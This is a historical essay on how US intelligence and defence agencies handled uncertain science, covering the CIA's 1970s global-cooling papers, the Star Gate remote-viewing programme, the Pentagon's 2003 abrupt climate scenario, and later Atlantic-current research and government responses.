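The agency cared about climate because it affected food supplies. In 1972 drought struck the Soviet Union, India's monsoon was poor, and China had drought in the north and floods in the south. That summer the Soviet government bought 440 million bushels of American wheat, about 30% of a normal year's crop. By October 1973 American food prices were rising at 17.2%, according to *The Bryson synthesis* (Naylor, 2023), a history of how climate change became a political subject.

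The CIA's *A study of climatological research as it pertains to intelligence problems* (1974) was a 36-page working paper. The Black Vault, a website that publishes declassified documents, reproduces its opening, which stated that the western world's leading climatologists had "confirmed recent reports of a detrimental global climatic change". The paper relied on a University of Wisconsin forecast that the climate was returning to that of the "neo-boreal era", roughly 1600 to 1850, which it described as a time of drought, famine and political unrest in the West.

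They also estimated that a fall of 1°C would cut the number of people fed per hectare of arable land from three to little more than two in Europe, and from seven to four in China, according to a passage quoted in Intel Today's *CIA: "Climatological Research as it Pertains to Intelligence Problems"* (2017), on a website sympathetic to sceptics of global warming. They expected a major drought in India every four years and thought 150 million people could starve, according to an old newspaper report reprinted in the Australian magazine Quadrant.

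The CIA's Office of Political Research produced *Potential Implications of Trends in World Population, Food Production, and Climate* (1974) and noted on the first page that the paper was not an official CIA position. It was more careful with numbers than the other paper, stating that too little was known about how a cooler climate would affect yields to predict the effect on harvests. That is hard to reconcile with the other paper's figures per hectare.

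They were less careful in describing what climatologists agreed on. They wrote of a "growing consensus among leading climatologists that the world is undergoing a cooling trend". This was nearly right about the recent past. J. Murray Mitchell, an American climatologist, had shown in 1963 that average temperatures had been falling since the 1940s, and by the early 1970s climatologists widely accepted his result but could not explain it. They had not agreed on whether the cooling would continue, which a government needed to know to plan its food policy.

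The forecast relied on the work of Hubert Lamb and Reid Bryson. Lamb, a British climatologist, reported that 22 of the 27 forecasting methods he had examined predicted cooling for the rest of the century. Bryson, of the University of Wisconsin, supplied a theory, which fills a six-page annex. He thought that dust from volcanoes, farming and industry was blocking sunlight and more than cancelling the warming effect of carbon dioxide. In his theory, the dust cooled the poles more than the tropics, and the larger difference in temperature pushed the monsoon rains south, away from India and the dry Sahel region of Africa. He expected it to take at least 40 to 60 years for the weather to become as good for farming as it had been.

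The analysts wrote that if the cooling was severe, populations in poor countries would have to fall to the number the food supply could support. Hungry military powers would try to get grain however they could, and armies might back large migrations. The analysts thought nuclear blackmail "not inconceivable" and worried that some government might try to melt the Arctic ice cap. The Pentagon's 2003 scenario of abrupt climate change also included famine and armed competition for food.

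### One school taken for a field

Bryson had forecast typhoons for the American forces in the Second World War. He later recalled that an admiral had ignored one of his warnings and that 790 sailors had died. According to Naylor's *Reid Bryson*, a friend told Bryson in June 1974 that it was dangerous to make public forecasts on such uncertain evidence, and Bryson answered with a wartime story and said he had sworn to stick his neck out whenever a forecast might save a life.

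Many politicians first heard about climate from Bryson. In October 1973 he told a Senate hearing that temperatures would probably fall for at least another four decades. He showed the senators a graph of a thousand years of Icelandic temperatures, a kind of evidence that the CIA's food paper also used. Hubert Humphrey, the former vice-president, chaired the hearing and asked whether other academics shared Bryson's views. Bryson avoided the question. He replied that at most three small groups in the country, including his own, were working on how climate change would affect agriculture. Humphrey then asked about his funding.

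The CIA's analysts also needed an answer to Humphrey's question, and they could have found one. According to Naylor, leading atmospheric scientists agreed that nobody yet understood the climate well enough to make long-term forecasts. Mitchell, who had discovered the cooling, had calculated that dust from human activity was not enough to explain it. Lamb and Bryson had also not reached their views independently of each other. They wrote an article together in 1974, and in May of that year they met in Bonn with the German climatologist Hermann Flohn and others. The group stated that even the most optimistic experts would consider major crop failures within a decade nearly certain. An article published by the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, described the meeting and pointed out that not all climate experts agreed that climates were getting worse.

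*The Myth of the 1970s Global Cooling Scientific Consensus* (2008) is the best measure of what the field thought. Peterson, Connolley and Fleck searched the archives of the American Meteorological Society, *Nature* and the journal library JSTOR for papers published from 1965 to 1979 that dealt with climate over the coming decades or century. They sorted the papers by whether they pointed to cooling, warming or neither, and counted how often other researchers had cited them by 1983. The middle row of the table is a count from their list of papers.

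| | Cooling | Neutral | Warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers, 1965–1979 | 7 | 20 | 44 |
| Papers dated before 1974 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Citations up to 1983 | 325 | 424 | 2,043 |

These counts don't show how many papers predicted warming or cooling, because many of the papers contained no forecast. Peterson and colleagues counted a paper as "warming" if, for example, it estimated the effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. They also set out to refute a myth, which they blamed partly on selective reading by the press. But Naylor points out that a minority of academics had actively encouraged it.

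It is fairest to judge the CIA against the papers dated before 1974, because most of the evidence for warming came later. An analyst who read all 20 would have found no consensus on warming and even less support for cooling. Bryson was more guarded in print, and Peterson and colleagues class his 1974 article in *Science* as neutral. The government also had a contrary assessment from 1965, when a panel of President Johnson's science advisers warned that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels might cause "measurable and perhaps marked" changes in climate by 2000.

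The analysts mistakenly attached a forecast that only one school was making to an observation that most climatologists accepted. The mistake was easy to make because that school was willing to talk, while most climatologists disliked making predictions in public. A member of a National Academy committee even came to Bryson's office to tell him to stop speaking to reporters. Anyone who looked for expert opinion in newspapers and congressional hearings would often have found Bryson, and seldom the people who thought the question couldn't be answered.

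A few years later, the National Defense University used a better method. For *Climate change to the year 2000*, a survey carried out with the Department of Agriculture and others, it asked 24 leading climatologists what they expected. Taken together, their answers leaned towards slight warming. The panel was small, but the survey showed how opinion was spread and required no new science.

### What the analysts got right

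"A Study of Climatological Research as it Pertains to Intelligence Problems" posed two key questions, the first of which was whether the agency could depend on climatology to project the future accurately. That was the right question, and most leading atmospheric scientists would have said no, although the paper's first sentence reads as if they had said yes.

The food paper includes a footnoted dissent from the CIA's Office of Economic Research, which thought too little was known about possible climate change to justify discussing its effects on food at all. The paper describes its own discussion of a cooler world as highly speculative, and its main recommendation was to investigate how far the cooling might go.

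Their analysis of food supply was the strongest part, since much of it did not depend on cooling. They considered two cases, one with normal weather and one with continued cooling. With normal weather, even optimists expected grain consumption in poor countries to rise only from 181 to 186 kilograms a person by 1985, while those countries' net grain imports rose from 15.5 million tonnes to between 40 and 45 million. The United States already supplied nearly three-quarters of the world's net grain exports. It had run down its stocks and brought almost all its reserve farmland back into use, so one bad harvest in a major region could cause famine elsewhere.

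Larger grain reserves would therefore have been useful whether or not the world cooled, which makes them a good candidate for a no-regrets measure. Bryson had been calling for them since 1973, but the government wanted to grow and sell as much food as possible and never seriously considered his proposal.

### A rival's interest in psychics

The case for remote viewing came from reports American officials received in the late 1960s and early 1970s that Soviet laboratories were studying telepathy and similar powers with military support. In 1972 the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which serves the armed forces, issued a report called *Controlled Offensive Behavior: USSR*. It warned that such research might eventually let the Soviet Union learn the contents of secret American documents or even kill officials from a distance.

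In the same year, the CIA gave a small contract to Harold Puthoff and Russell Targ, two laser physicists at the Stanford Research Institute. The CIA withdrew after a few years, but the Air Force, the Army and the DIA took over the funding. From the late 1970s, the Army also kept its own team of viewers at Fort Meade in Maryland. The programme went through several code names, ending with Star Gate, and cost about $20 million in all.

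Charlie Rose, a congressman on the House intelligence committee, called remote viewing a cheap radar system and said the country would be in serious trouble if only the Russians had it. His argument has some force, because a rival who could read any document in any safe would do enormous damage, and remote viewing cost less than $1 million a year on average.

But a rival's interest says little about whether something works, because governments fund a great many bad ideas. Suppose officials give psychic spying a 1% chance of being real. Suppose also that a rival would fund it in 90% of cases if it were real and in 50% if it were not. Learning that the rival is funding it should then raise the estimate only to 1.8%:

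(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.5) = 0.018.

Agencies learn even less from a rival's programme if the rival is copying them. Around 1960, French magazines reported that the US Navy had tested telepathy aboard the submarine *Nautilus*. The Navy denied it, but Leonid Vasiliev, a physiologist in Leningrad, used the story to argue for research in the Soviet Union. Reports of Soviet work then helped persuade the Americans to pursue their own. Each government could treat the other's programme as evidence of an ability that neither had shown to exist.

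Rose's argument therefore supports a short, cheap attempt to find out whether remote viewing worked, but not 23 years of funding. In 1988 a committee of the National Research Council, reporting to the Army, found that 130 years of research gave no scientific justification for believing in psychic powers. The programme continued another seven years, partly because it had supporters in Congress.

### What the tests did

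In the early experiments at Stanford Research Institute, a colleague drove to a place chosen at random while the viewer stayed in a closed room and described whatever came to mind. A judge then visited the sites and tried to match each description to its site. In the best-known series, Pat Price, a former police official, described nine places, and a judge matched seven of the descriptions correctly.

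The psychologists David Marks and Richard Kammann later examined the transcripts and found clues in them. For example, a remark about the previous day's targets helped a judge work out the order of the sessions. Marks showed that he could match transcripts to sites from such clues alone, without visiting the sites.

Later researchers tightened the procedure. They used photographs as targets and gave the judge five pictures, one of them the real target, to rank by how well they fitted the viewer's drawing and description. Guessing gives the real target an average rank of 3. The researchers measured success by the effect size, which is how far the average rank improves on 3, divided by the standard deviation expected from guessing:

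effect size = (3 − average rank) / √2.

The effect size was about 0.2, which corresponds to an average rank of about 2.7. This is a small improvement on chance, but over 1,000 sessions it would be more than six standard errors away from it, so luck would be a very poor explanation.

An intelligence officer has a harder task than the judge, who knows that one of five pictures is correct. In 1974 the CIA gave Price the coordinates of a secret Soviet site at Semipalatinsk. He drew a huge crane that looked much like one in satellite photographs, but he also described many things that were not there. Analysts could tell the crane from the errors only because they already had the photographs.

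### The evaluation of 1995

In 1995 Congress wanted the CIA to take the programme back from the DIA. The CIA first commissioned an outside review from the American Institutes for Research, a non-profit. The reviewers asked two academics to assess the laboratory work: Jessica Utts, a statistician at the University of California, Davis, who had published with the programme's researchers, and Ray Hyman, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, who had criticised psychic research for decades.

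The two reviewers agreed on more than their reputations would suggest. Both thought that the recent experiments avoided the obvious flaws of the early ones and that the results were too strong to be chance. Utts concluded that researchers had established psychic functioning by the standards of any other science. She pointed to effects of similar size in other laboratories and recommended that researchers stop trying to prove that psychic functioning existed and study how it worked.

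Hyman replied that a result that is not due to luck still needs an explanation. Psychic researchers define their subject as whatever remains once ordinary causes are ruled out, so an unnoticed error looks exactly like a success. The recent experiments had relied on a single judge, who also led the research, and no outside group had repeated them. Hyman could not identify a flaw in the experiments, but he thought it far too early to rule one out.

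Hyman's argument was stronger. The statistics could rule out luck, but they could not show whether the results came from an unknown power or an unknown mistake, and the experiments with Price had already contained a mistake that took outsiders years to find. Independent teams could have made progress on the question by repeating the work with other judges, rather than analysing the same numbers again.

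The reviewers could make a recommendation without settling that question, because they also interviewed the people who had asked the viewers for intelligence. These users said the reports sometimes got general background right but were vague and often wrong on specifics. In some striking successes, the viewers had known more about the target beforehand than their admirers realised. The reviewers found no case where remote viewing had guided an intelligence operation, and they recommended against continuing the programme. Edwin May, who had led the research, objected that they had looked at only a small part of the programme's record and that the CIA had made up its mind in advance. His complaint about the narrow sample was reasonable, but it did not include an example of an operation that remote viewing had guided.

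### How each bet ended

Climatologists were already studying global cooling for their own reasons and publishing their results, so the CIA did not have to disprove it. In 1976 two researchers found that the Southern Hemisphere had been warming while the north cooled. By 1978 the climate scientist James Hansen and his colleagues had compared the cooling effect of dust from a volcanic eruption in Bali with the warming from greenhouse gases, and concluded that the warming had become dominant. In 1979 a National Research Council panel estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the world by 1.5 to 4.5°C, and did not mention a coming ice age.

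The correction took about five years and did the agency no harm, but the papers continued to attract attention long afterwards. The Library of Congress had been distributing the climatology paper since the 1970s, yet in 2009 The Spectator's *The CIA's global cooling files* presented it as a secret document that explained why older people felt they had heard climate warnings before. Writers who doubt global warming still use the supposed consensus on cooling to argue that climatologists cannot be trusted.

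Remote viewing had no such outside check. Much of the work was secret, and few scientists wanted to spend their careers testing it. The same small group ran the experiments for years, and doubters could be told that the best results were classified. The programme ended only after an order from Congress and a commissioned review. The review succeeded largely because the reviewers also asked whether anybody had used the intelligence, which the agencies could have asked at any time in the previous 20 years. The government closed the programme even though Utts and Hyman still disagreed about the science.

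## The Pentagon's abrupt climate scenario and what followed

Nearly 30 years after the CIA's papers on global cooling, the Pentagon paid for its own scenario of a colder world with more hunger. By then climatologists agreed that the world was warming, and the scenario presented that warming as the cause of the cold.

The account relied on two scientific claims, only one of which had broad support. The first was that greenhouse gases were gradually warming the planet. In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, judged that these gases had probably caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years. American agencies did most of their climate planning after scientists had come to agree on this. The second claim was that gradual warming could abruptly shut down a system of Atlantic currents that keeps northern Europe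 mild. Oceanographers still dispute how likely that is and when it would happen.

### From meltwater to war

Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, commissioned *An Abrupt Climate Change Scenario and Its Implications* (Schwartz and Randall, 2003) from Global Business Network, Peter Schwartz's consultancy. Schwartz and Randall wrote that they wanted to "imagine the unthinkable". They interviewed climate scientists and drew on *Abrupt Climate Change*, a 2002 National Research Council study that explained how a slow push can carry the climate across a threshold, after which the climate changes much faster than the push.

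The threshold in their scenario is in the North Atlantic. Warm, salty water flows north near the surface and loses heat to the air. It becomes dense enough to sink and returns south at depth, while more warm water moves north to replace it. Melting ice and heavier rain add fresh water, which is lighter than salt water and sinks less easily, so the flow weakens. It then carries less salt north, which makes the northern water fresher still. Past some point, the weakening could continue on its own. Schwartz and Randall reproduced a graph from the council's study showing that northern seas had become less salty over 40 years. In their caption, they called this early evidence that a collapse "may be imminent".

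Schwartz and Randall based the scenario's effects on a real event about 8,200 years ago, when Greenland cooled by roughly 5°F (2.8°C) and stayed cold for about a century. They could have chosen the Younger Dryas, which began about 12,700 years ago, cooled Greenland by at least 27°F (15°C) and lasted 1,300 years, or the much milder Little Ice Age of 1300 to 1850. The middle case was a sensible choice, but it is a doubtful guide to the present. They described it as a sudden cooling after a long warm period much like today's. Most researchers blame the cooling on a flood from an enormous lake of meltwater that had built up behind the North American ice sheet, and no such lake exists now.

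In the scenario, the world warms until 2010 and then the current collapses. Over the next ten years, average temperatures fall by up to 6°F (3.3°C) in northern Europe and up to 5°F in Asia and North America, while parts of the Southern Hemisphere warm by up to 4°F. Northern Europe loses nearly 30% of its rain. Crop yields fall by 10–25%, and sea ice and storms interrupt energy supplies. The United States and Australia close their borders and live off their own resources. Poorer countries fight over food, water and fuel, and Japan, South Korea and Germany acquire nuclear weapons.

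The claim that hunger leads to war has the least support. Schwartz and Randall took it from the archaeologist Steven LeBlanc, whose view they summarised as "Every time there is a choice between starving and raiding, humans raid." They acknowledged that academics had long debated whether scarcity alone makes countries fight, but called it undeniable that severe environmental problems would probably increase conflict.

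The scientists Schwartz and Randall consulted supported the project but cautioned that the changes would most likely occur in a few regions rather than across the globe, and might be considerably smaller than the scenario described. The first caution undermines an assumption the scenario depends on. Schwartz and Randall counted only five or six key grain-growing regions in the world and argued that food supplies could not withstand severe weather in several of them at once. Northern Europe is not on their list, so if the worst of the cold stayed there, most of the world's major grain regions would escape it.

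Schwartz and Randall gave no probability. In their summary they called the risk "uncertain and quite possibly small", but later they wrote that the real question was when abrupt change would happen, not whether it would. They supported this with a count of at least eight such events in the geological record, which they had earlier spread over 730,000 years. On that count, the chance of one starting in any given decade is

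10 × 8 / 730,000 ≈ 0.0001,

or about 1 in 9,000. The case for planning therefore depends on how far modern warming has raised the odds, and the eight past events cannot show that.

Their recommendations were much more modest than the story. They wanted better climate models, studies of the likely effects on food, water and energy, and a way to measure which countries were most vulnerable. They also recommended no-regrets measures, such as better water management, and teams to rehearse responses to mass migration, epidemics and food shortages. Finally, they proposed research into adding gases such as hydrofluorocarbons to the air to offset the cooling, though they noted that this could cause conflict between countries. The other recommendations would have been useful even if the world only warmed gradually, but adding these gases would then have made the warming worse.

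### A scenario read as a forecast

The report attracted little public attention until February 2004, when the British newspaper The Observer claimed that American officials had censored it because global warming might become an issue in that year's presidential election. *Pentagon Report*, a Democracy Now! broadcast, described a worst-case scenario in which climate change over the next 20 years could lead to millions of deaths from war and natural disasters. The censorship claim is hard to assess because a form attached to the Defense Department's archived copy marks the report as approved for public release but gives no approval date.

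The Pentagon played the report down. According to AFP's *Pentagon downplays report on climate change that it commissioned* (2004), Marshall said that the report reflected the limits of scientific models and that "much of what this study predicts is still speculation". This was true, but he had asked for speculation, and by using the word "predicts" he misdescribed the scenario as a forecast, as the newspapers had.

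Schwartz and Randall had written that they meant to dramatise the possible effects of abrupt climate change on an unprepared society, not to predict how the climate would change. But they gave years for particular wars and floods and told much of the story in the present tense. Wallace Broecker, the oceanographer who had popularised the idea of an ocean "conveyor", objected in a letter to *Science* that exaggerated scenarios only increased the polarisation over global warming.

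### How the dated events turned out

Many of the scenario's dates have now passed.

| Date | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2010 | The world warms by 0.5°F (0.28°C) a decade | It warmed by about 0.2°C a decade |
| 2007 | A storm breaks Dutch sea defences and makes The Hague unliveable | No such flood |
| By 2010 | Arctic sea ice is mostly gone in summer | About 4.6 million km² remained at the 2010 minimum, roughly a quarter below the 1981–2010 average |
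| 2010 | The Atlantic current starts to collapse | It did not collapse |
| 2010 | Mass migration towards Burma, with border skirmishes in Bangladesh, India and China | In 2017 more than 700,000 Rohingya fled from Burma to Bangladesh to escape the army |
| 2010–2020 | Northern Europe cools by up to 6°F | Europe warmed |
| 2012 | Japan develops the means to project force abroad | Japan began converting ships to carry fighter jets after 2018, mainly because of China |
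| 2018 | Russia joins the European Union | The EU had had sanctions on Russia since 2014 |
| 2018 | China intervenes in Kazakhstan to protect pipelines | It did not |
| 2020 | Conflicts in the Persian Gulf and Caspian push up oil prices | Prices crashed when the pandemic cut demand |

The report's timeline of conflicts has 17 entries dated from 2010 to 2020. Most of them plainly did not happen. A few, such as disagreements with Canada and Mexico over water, are so vague that a reader could always find an event that matches.

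Counting each of these as a separate failure would be unfair, because the political events were supposed to follow from the collapse of the current and so remain untested. The only fair test is the warming phase before 2010, which did not depend on the collapse. Schwartz and Randall correctly predicted the direction of change in that phase, but always expected too much too soon.

"An Abrupt Climate Change Scenario and Its Implications for United States National Security" includes one statement that is closer to a real forecast. It says it is "quite plausible" that clear and reliable evidence of an imminent abrupt shift would appear within a decade. That evidence had not appeared by 2013. Oceanographers were still arguing about the evidence in 2026, so anyone who had put off a decision in 2003 until the science was settled would still be waiting.

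### What oceanographers have learned since

Oceanographers now usually call the system the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation, or AMOC. It overlaps with the Gulf Stream, but winds also drive the Gulf Stream, so it would not stop if the AMOC collapsed. Continuous measurements began only in 2004, so the record is short for a system that varies naturally from year to year. In 2009–10, the flow fell by about 30% for more than a year and then recovered. An official watching for signs of the 2003 scenario would have seen this sharp drop in the same year the scenario gave for the collapse.

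In 2013 the IPCC called a collapse before 2100 "very unlikely", which it defines as a chance below 10%. Its 2021 assessment expected the current to weaken over the century and expressed only "medium confidence" that it would not collapse abruptly before 2100. Green Matters' *Iceland May Turn Into a 'Giant Glacier'* (2026) attributes the older phrase, "very unlikely", to the 2021 assessment. The newer wording is less reassuring, but it shows only that the panel is less sure of its answer, not that a collapse has become more likely.

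Much of the uncertainty comes from disagreement between computer models. Some show no further slowdown this century and others show a slowdown of up to 65%, even if countries gradually cut carbon emissions to zero, according to *Το ρεύμα που κρατά την Ευρώπη «ζεστή» μπορεί να καταρρεύσει* (2026), a report in the Greek newspaper Ta Nea. The IPCC's central estimates of the slowdown range from 24% to 39%, depending on emissions.

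Two recent studies made the outlook seem worse. In 2025 researchers extended climate simulations beyond 2100, and Green Matters reports that the current eventually collapsed in all nine simulations with high emissions and in a quarter of those that met the goals of the Paris climate agreement. That quarter would be a probability only if the models were a fair sample of how the ocean might behave.

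In the other study, published in *Science Advances* in April 2026, Valentin Portmann and his colleagues in France tested four statistical methods for weighting models by how well they match observations, including the temperature and saltiness of the Atlantic's surface. The best method projected that the current would slow by 43–59% by 2100, according to Live Science's *'Nations need to prepare now'*. That is about 60% more weakening than the models' plain average. Stefan Rahmstorf of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, who has studied the current for 35 years, concluded that the pessimistic models were the realistic ones. Laura Jackson of Britain's Met Office replied that it was still an open question which projections were most likely.

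Jackson's caution is reasonable. A model that matches today's ocean well may still respond wrongly to warming that nobody has observed. Measurements can be wrong too. Researchers track part of the circulation through the voltage it creates in an old telephone cable between Florida and the Bahamas. Lanusse's *The Atlantic Won’t Give Us an Appointment* describes a 2024 study which found that this record had not properly allowed for changes in the Earth's magnetic field. Once researchers corrected it, an apparent long-term weakening disappeared. However, newer results, based on water pressure measured by instruments in the Atlantic, show a 10% decline between 2004 and 2026, according to UA.News' *Study records 10% weakening of AMOC in 2004–2026*, which adds that the research is still under peer review.

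Nobody knows how much warming would cause the Atlantic circulation to collapse. Estimates range from 1.4°C above pre-industrial levels, which the world has roughly reached, to 8°C, according to *Мистериозна аномалия в Атлантическия океан може да донесе екстремни студове и бури*, a Bulgarian summary of reporting by The Telegraph. There may be no fixed threshold. Utrecht University researchers suggest that the speed of warming could determine whether the circulation survives, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Just Found a Hidden Factor That Could Trigger an Atlantic Ocean* (2026). A government that chose a temperature as its trigger for action might therefore be watching the wrong indicator.

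A collapse might also be permanent on any timescale that matters to a government. Antena 3's *Un colaps general al curenților oceanici AMOC ar schimba iremediabil oceanele lumii* reports simulations in which Potsdam Institute researchers stopped the current by adding fresh water, then removed the extra water. The current recovered when carbon dioxide was at its pre-industrial level of 280 parts per million, but not when it was at 350 or more. The present level is about 430.

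Rahmstorf has raised his estimate of the danger from about 5% to around 50%. In UA.News' *Scientist puts risk of Atlantic current system collapse at 50%*, the new figure is the chance that the current will cross a critical threshold this century. The British government cites scientific reports that an abrupt collapse this century is unlikely. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the collapse could come decades after the threshold is crossed. The date of the threshold matters most for cutting emissions, since cuts made after it may come too late, but the date of the collapse matters more to an official deciding when harbours will need icebreakers.

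Researchers now think a collapse could cool Europe by about 5°C or more, so the 3.3°C in Schwartz and Randall's 2003 scenario was not excessive. The scenario mainly exaggerated the speed, since a full collapse would probably take decades. One part of the system, the circular current south of Greenland, could change faster. Swinda Falkena of Utrecht University sees a considerable risk that it will begin to fail within the next 20 years, and some studies suggest that major changes there could take only a decade. Such changes would bring colder winters and droughts to parts of Europe but would not freeze the whole north.

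### Iceland prepares

In September 2025 Iceland's National Security Council classed the possible collapse of an Atlantic Ocean current as a national security risk, according to a CNN report relayed in Avaz's *Ključni sistem okeanskih struja mogao bi se urušiti*. Research published that August had alarmed the climate minister, Jóhann Páll Jóhannsson, who briefed the government on it. He told Reuters that this was the first time a specific climate phenomenon had gone to the council as a possible threat to the country's existence. "We cannot afford to wait for definitive, long-term research before acting," he said, according to Withers and Jacobsen's *Iceland sees security risk, existential threat in Atlantic Ocean current’s possible collapse*.

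The decision put ministries on alert and required them to coordinate. They began assessing risks to energy, food, infrastructure and shipping, and developing a disaster preparedness policy. On 15 October 2026 the environment ministry ran a tabletop exercise in which officials responded to a collapse, according to Antena 3's *Islanda simulează un posibil dezastru climatic, provocat de colapsul AMOC*. Teige (2026), in *Iceland Puts More Money Into Ocean Monitoring*, reported that the government increased funding for ocean monitoring in November but still could not say what a collapse would cost.

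Iceland has good reason to act before larger countries do. It depends on fishing and shipping, sea ice could block its coast, and it could not move its farms or people to a warmer region. Almost everything it has done so far, including monitoring, planning and exercises, is cheap, so little money would be wasted if the current does not collapse. Much of the work on food and energy supplies would also help after a volcanic eruption.

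More expensive preparations would be harder to justify, because it is unclear how much harm they could prevent. Jóhannsson has said that the climate might change so drastically that Icelanders could not adapt. If he is right, a large adaptation programme would be poor value however likely the collapse is. Cutting emissions could make a collapse less likely, but Iceland's share of the world total is tiny. The security classification may therefore do most good by persuading bigger countries to act, which Iceland has also tried to do. It took the subject to the Arctic Circle conference in October, and Iceland Review's *Iceland Brings Atlantic Current Risks to Arctic Circle* (2026) notes that the agenda was explicit about the uncertainty.

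Other governments have reacted to much the same evidence in different ways. Norway wanted more research before deciding whether to call a collapse a security risk. Britain committed more than £81 million to research on climate tipping points, including early warning. By October 2026 the Netherlands was examining what a slowdown would mean for its flood defences and Finland was studying the possible consequences, according to Ziua News' *Scenariul care sperie guvernele europene* (2026), which draws on reporting by Politico.

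Aleksi Nummelin, an oceanographer at the Finnish Meteorological Institute, told Reuters that there was far more work on when the current might collapse than on what a collapse would do to societies. The Nordic Council of Ministers paid for a workshop of 60 experts on the consequences in October 2025. In December 2026 experts who had war-gamed a collapse warned of "severe social and economic consequences", according to Common Dreams' *Experts Who War-Gamed Ocean Current System Collapse Warn* (2026).

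### Scientists with security clearances

American agencies produced much more work on gradual warming, though it was less publicised. *A History of U.S. Defense, Intelligence, and Security Assessments of Climate Change* (Gleick, 2019) counts hundreds of official assessments of climate, water and the environment since the 1960s.

American spy satellites photographed huge areas of the Earth during the Cold War, and in the early 1990s the hydrologist Jeff Dozier suggested that the pictures could be useful to science. Al Gore, then a senator, took the idea to Robert Gates, the director of central intelligence. In 1992 they set up a task force of leading environmental scientists with security clearances, which grew into a programme called MEDEA in 1994. Its members examined secret images in an underground facility in Washington, according to *Environmental security intelligence* (Barnard, Johnson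 and Porter, 2021).

Both sides gained from the arrangement. In 1995 President Clinton declassified more than 800,000 satellite images taken between 1960 and 1972, which gave researchers a record of glaciers and coastlines they could not have obtained otherwise. MEDEA also chose about 530 places around the world for satellites to photograph repeatedly, and helped get six million of the Navy's ocean measurements released. In return, intelligence officers got advice from specialists they could not have hired, and the Navy used the work on Arctic ice thickness to learn where its submarines could fire missiles through the ice.

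MEDEA avoided two of the problems that had weakened the cooling papers and remote viewing. Its members came from many disciplines, so the agencies were less likely to mistake one school's opinion for that of a whole field. It also pushed for the release of data that outsiders could check. However, early members who used classified data could not show it to journal reviewers.

MEDEA's weakness was its dependence on political support. Long records are most valuable when uninterrupted, but political changes ended the programme twice. It first stopped in 2001, soon after its members sent the incoming Bush administration a report on the environment and national security. Congress later had it revived, and it ran until 2015. In 2019 Congress created a Climate Security Advisory Council with a similar role.

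### The argument against waiting for certainty

Eleven retired American generals and admirals argued for early action on climate change in a report by the CNA Corporation (2007), a non-profit that analyses defence questions. They looked 30 to 40 years ahead, about the time it takes to develop new military capabilities. They called it a "threat multiplier", meaning that drought, floods and food shortages would worsen conflicts that already had other causes. This claim was more careful than the one in the 2003 scenario. They wrote, for instance, that no recent war had been fought solely over water.

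Their chairman, Gordon Sullivan, a former Army chief of staff, said that a commander who waits for complete certainty will lose soldiers. "You have to act based on the trend line," he said. The officers added that they saw scientists' differing estimates as varying degrees of risk, not as an excuse for inaction.

Sullivan was right that some uncertainty always remains, but a trend alone is a poor guide. In 1974 temperatures had been falling, and the CIA's analysts wrongly expected them to keep falling. The officers had better grounds in 2007 because scientists could explain why the world was warming and broadly agreed that it would continue. Scientists were still uncertain how much and how fast it would warm, and how this would affect particular countries. The argument is therefore much stronger for gradual warming than for a collapse of the Atlantic current, where both the trend and the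 threshold are disputed.

The battlefield comparison also obscures how much the officers' recommendations differed in cost. They asked the Pentagon to include climate in its strategies, check which bases were at risk from rising seas, and use less fuel, which would make combat forces less vulnerable regardless of climate change. The existing science was certain enough to justify those steps. The officers also wanted the United States to help set targets for long-term cuts in greenhouse gases, a much more expensive commitment on which military experience offers little guidance.

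### An assessment built on other people's science

The officers also wanted intelligence agencies to assess the consequences of climate change. A government-wide study had already begun, and draft legislation in Congress gave it higher priority in the spring of 2007. Thomas Fingar, who chaired the National Intelligence Council, explained the method to two House committees in *National Intelligence Assessment on the National Security Implications of Global Climate Change* (Fingar, 2008). He said his analysts did not do climate research and had not evaluated the science. They used the IPCC's 2007 report as their baseline because the US government had reviewed it and scientists around the world respected it.

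The analysts relied mainly on a mid-range projection and concentrated on the years up to 2030, looking only briefly at what might follow. The choice of projection mattered less over so short a period, because scientists expected much the same warming for the next 20 to 25 years whatever countries did about emissions. The analysts could therefore concentrate on how governments cope with strain, which was the subject they knew best.

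Their conclusions differed greatly from those of the 2003 scenario. They judged that climate change alone was unlikely to cause any state to fail by 2030, though it would worsen poverty, social tensions and weak government. They thought conflict within countries was more likely than war between them. Most models suggested that the United States would benefit slightly over the next few decades, mainly from larger harvests, although many coastal bases faced a growing risk of flooding.

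Because the analysts took their science from outside, they could not choose a favourite theory, as their predecessors had done in 1974, but they also inherited the IPCC's mistakes. Fingar told Congress to expect sea level to rise no more than 75 mm above its 1980–1999 average by 2030. Satellites had already measured a rise of more than 100 mm between 1993 and 2024. Mid-range projections also leave out unlikely disasters, and Fingar did not mention a collapse of the Atlantic current in his statement. Schwartz and Randall had considered only the extreme case and the intelligence analysts only the middle one, so policymakers could not learn from either study how much weight to give the extreme.

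The full assessment remained secret, although it relied on public research. After it had been classified for 17 years, the National Security Archive's *Archive Calls on DNI to Declassify 2008 Report on Security Implications* (2025) asked for its release and quoted the remark that there was "no secret stuff in here". *How keeping climate data classified hurts developing countries* (2025) argues that such secrecy does most harm to the poor countries most exposed to climate change. Governments may have a reason to hide a judgement that a friendly state is close to collapse, but that would justify removing only a few passages.

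### Climate disappears from the threat list

The director of national intelligence gives Congress an Annual Threat Assessment, which lists the main dangers to the United States. Climate change had appeared in it for more than a decade, including during President Trump's first term. The 2019 edition warned that climate change and environmental damage would probably increase competition for resources and social discontent.

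The assessment that Tulsi Gabbard presented in March 2025 did not mention climate. *2025 Annual Threat Assessment First in Over A Decade to Omit Climate* (Sikorsky, 2025) notes that even a passage on Russia and the Arctic left out the melting ice. Axios' *Climate change taken off spy agencies' global threat list* (2025) attributes the change to the new administration's priorities. Later that year Gabbard gutted the National Intelligence Council office that covered climate and the environment, and accused it of pursuing a political agenda contrary to the president's security priorities.

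No scientific finding prompted the omission of climate change. Evidence for gradual warming was stronger in 2025 than in 2008, and within six months of Gabbard's testimony Iceland had classed abrupt change, the less certain danger, as a threat to its existence. A government may still reasonably decide that other threats deserve more space. Erin Sikorsky works for the Center for Climate and Security, which wants agencies to do more climate analysis, so she is not a neutral judge of what belongs on the list of threats.

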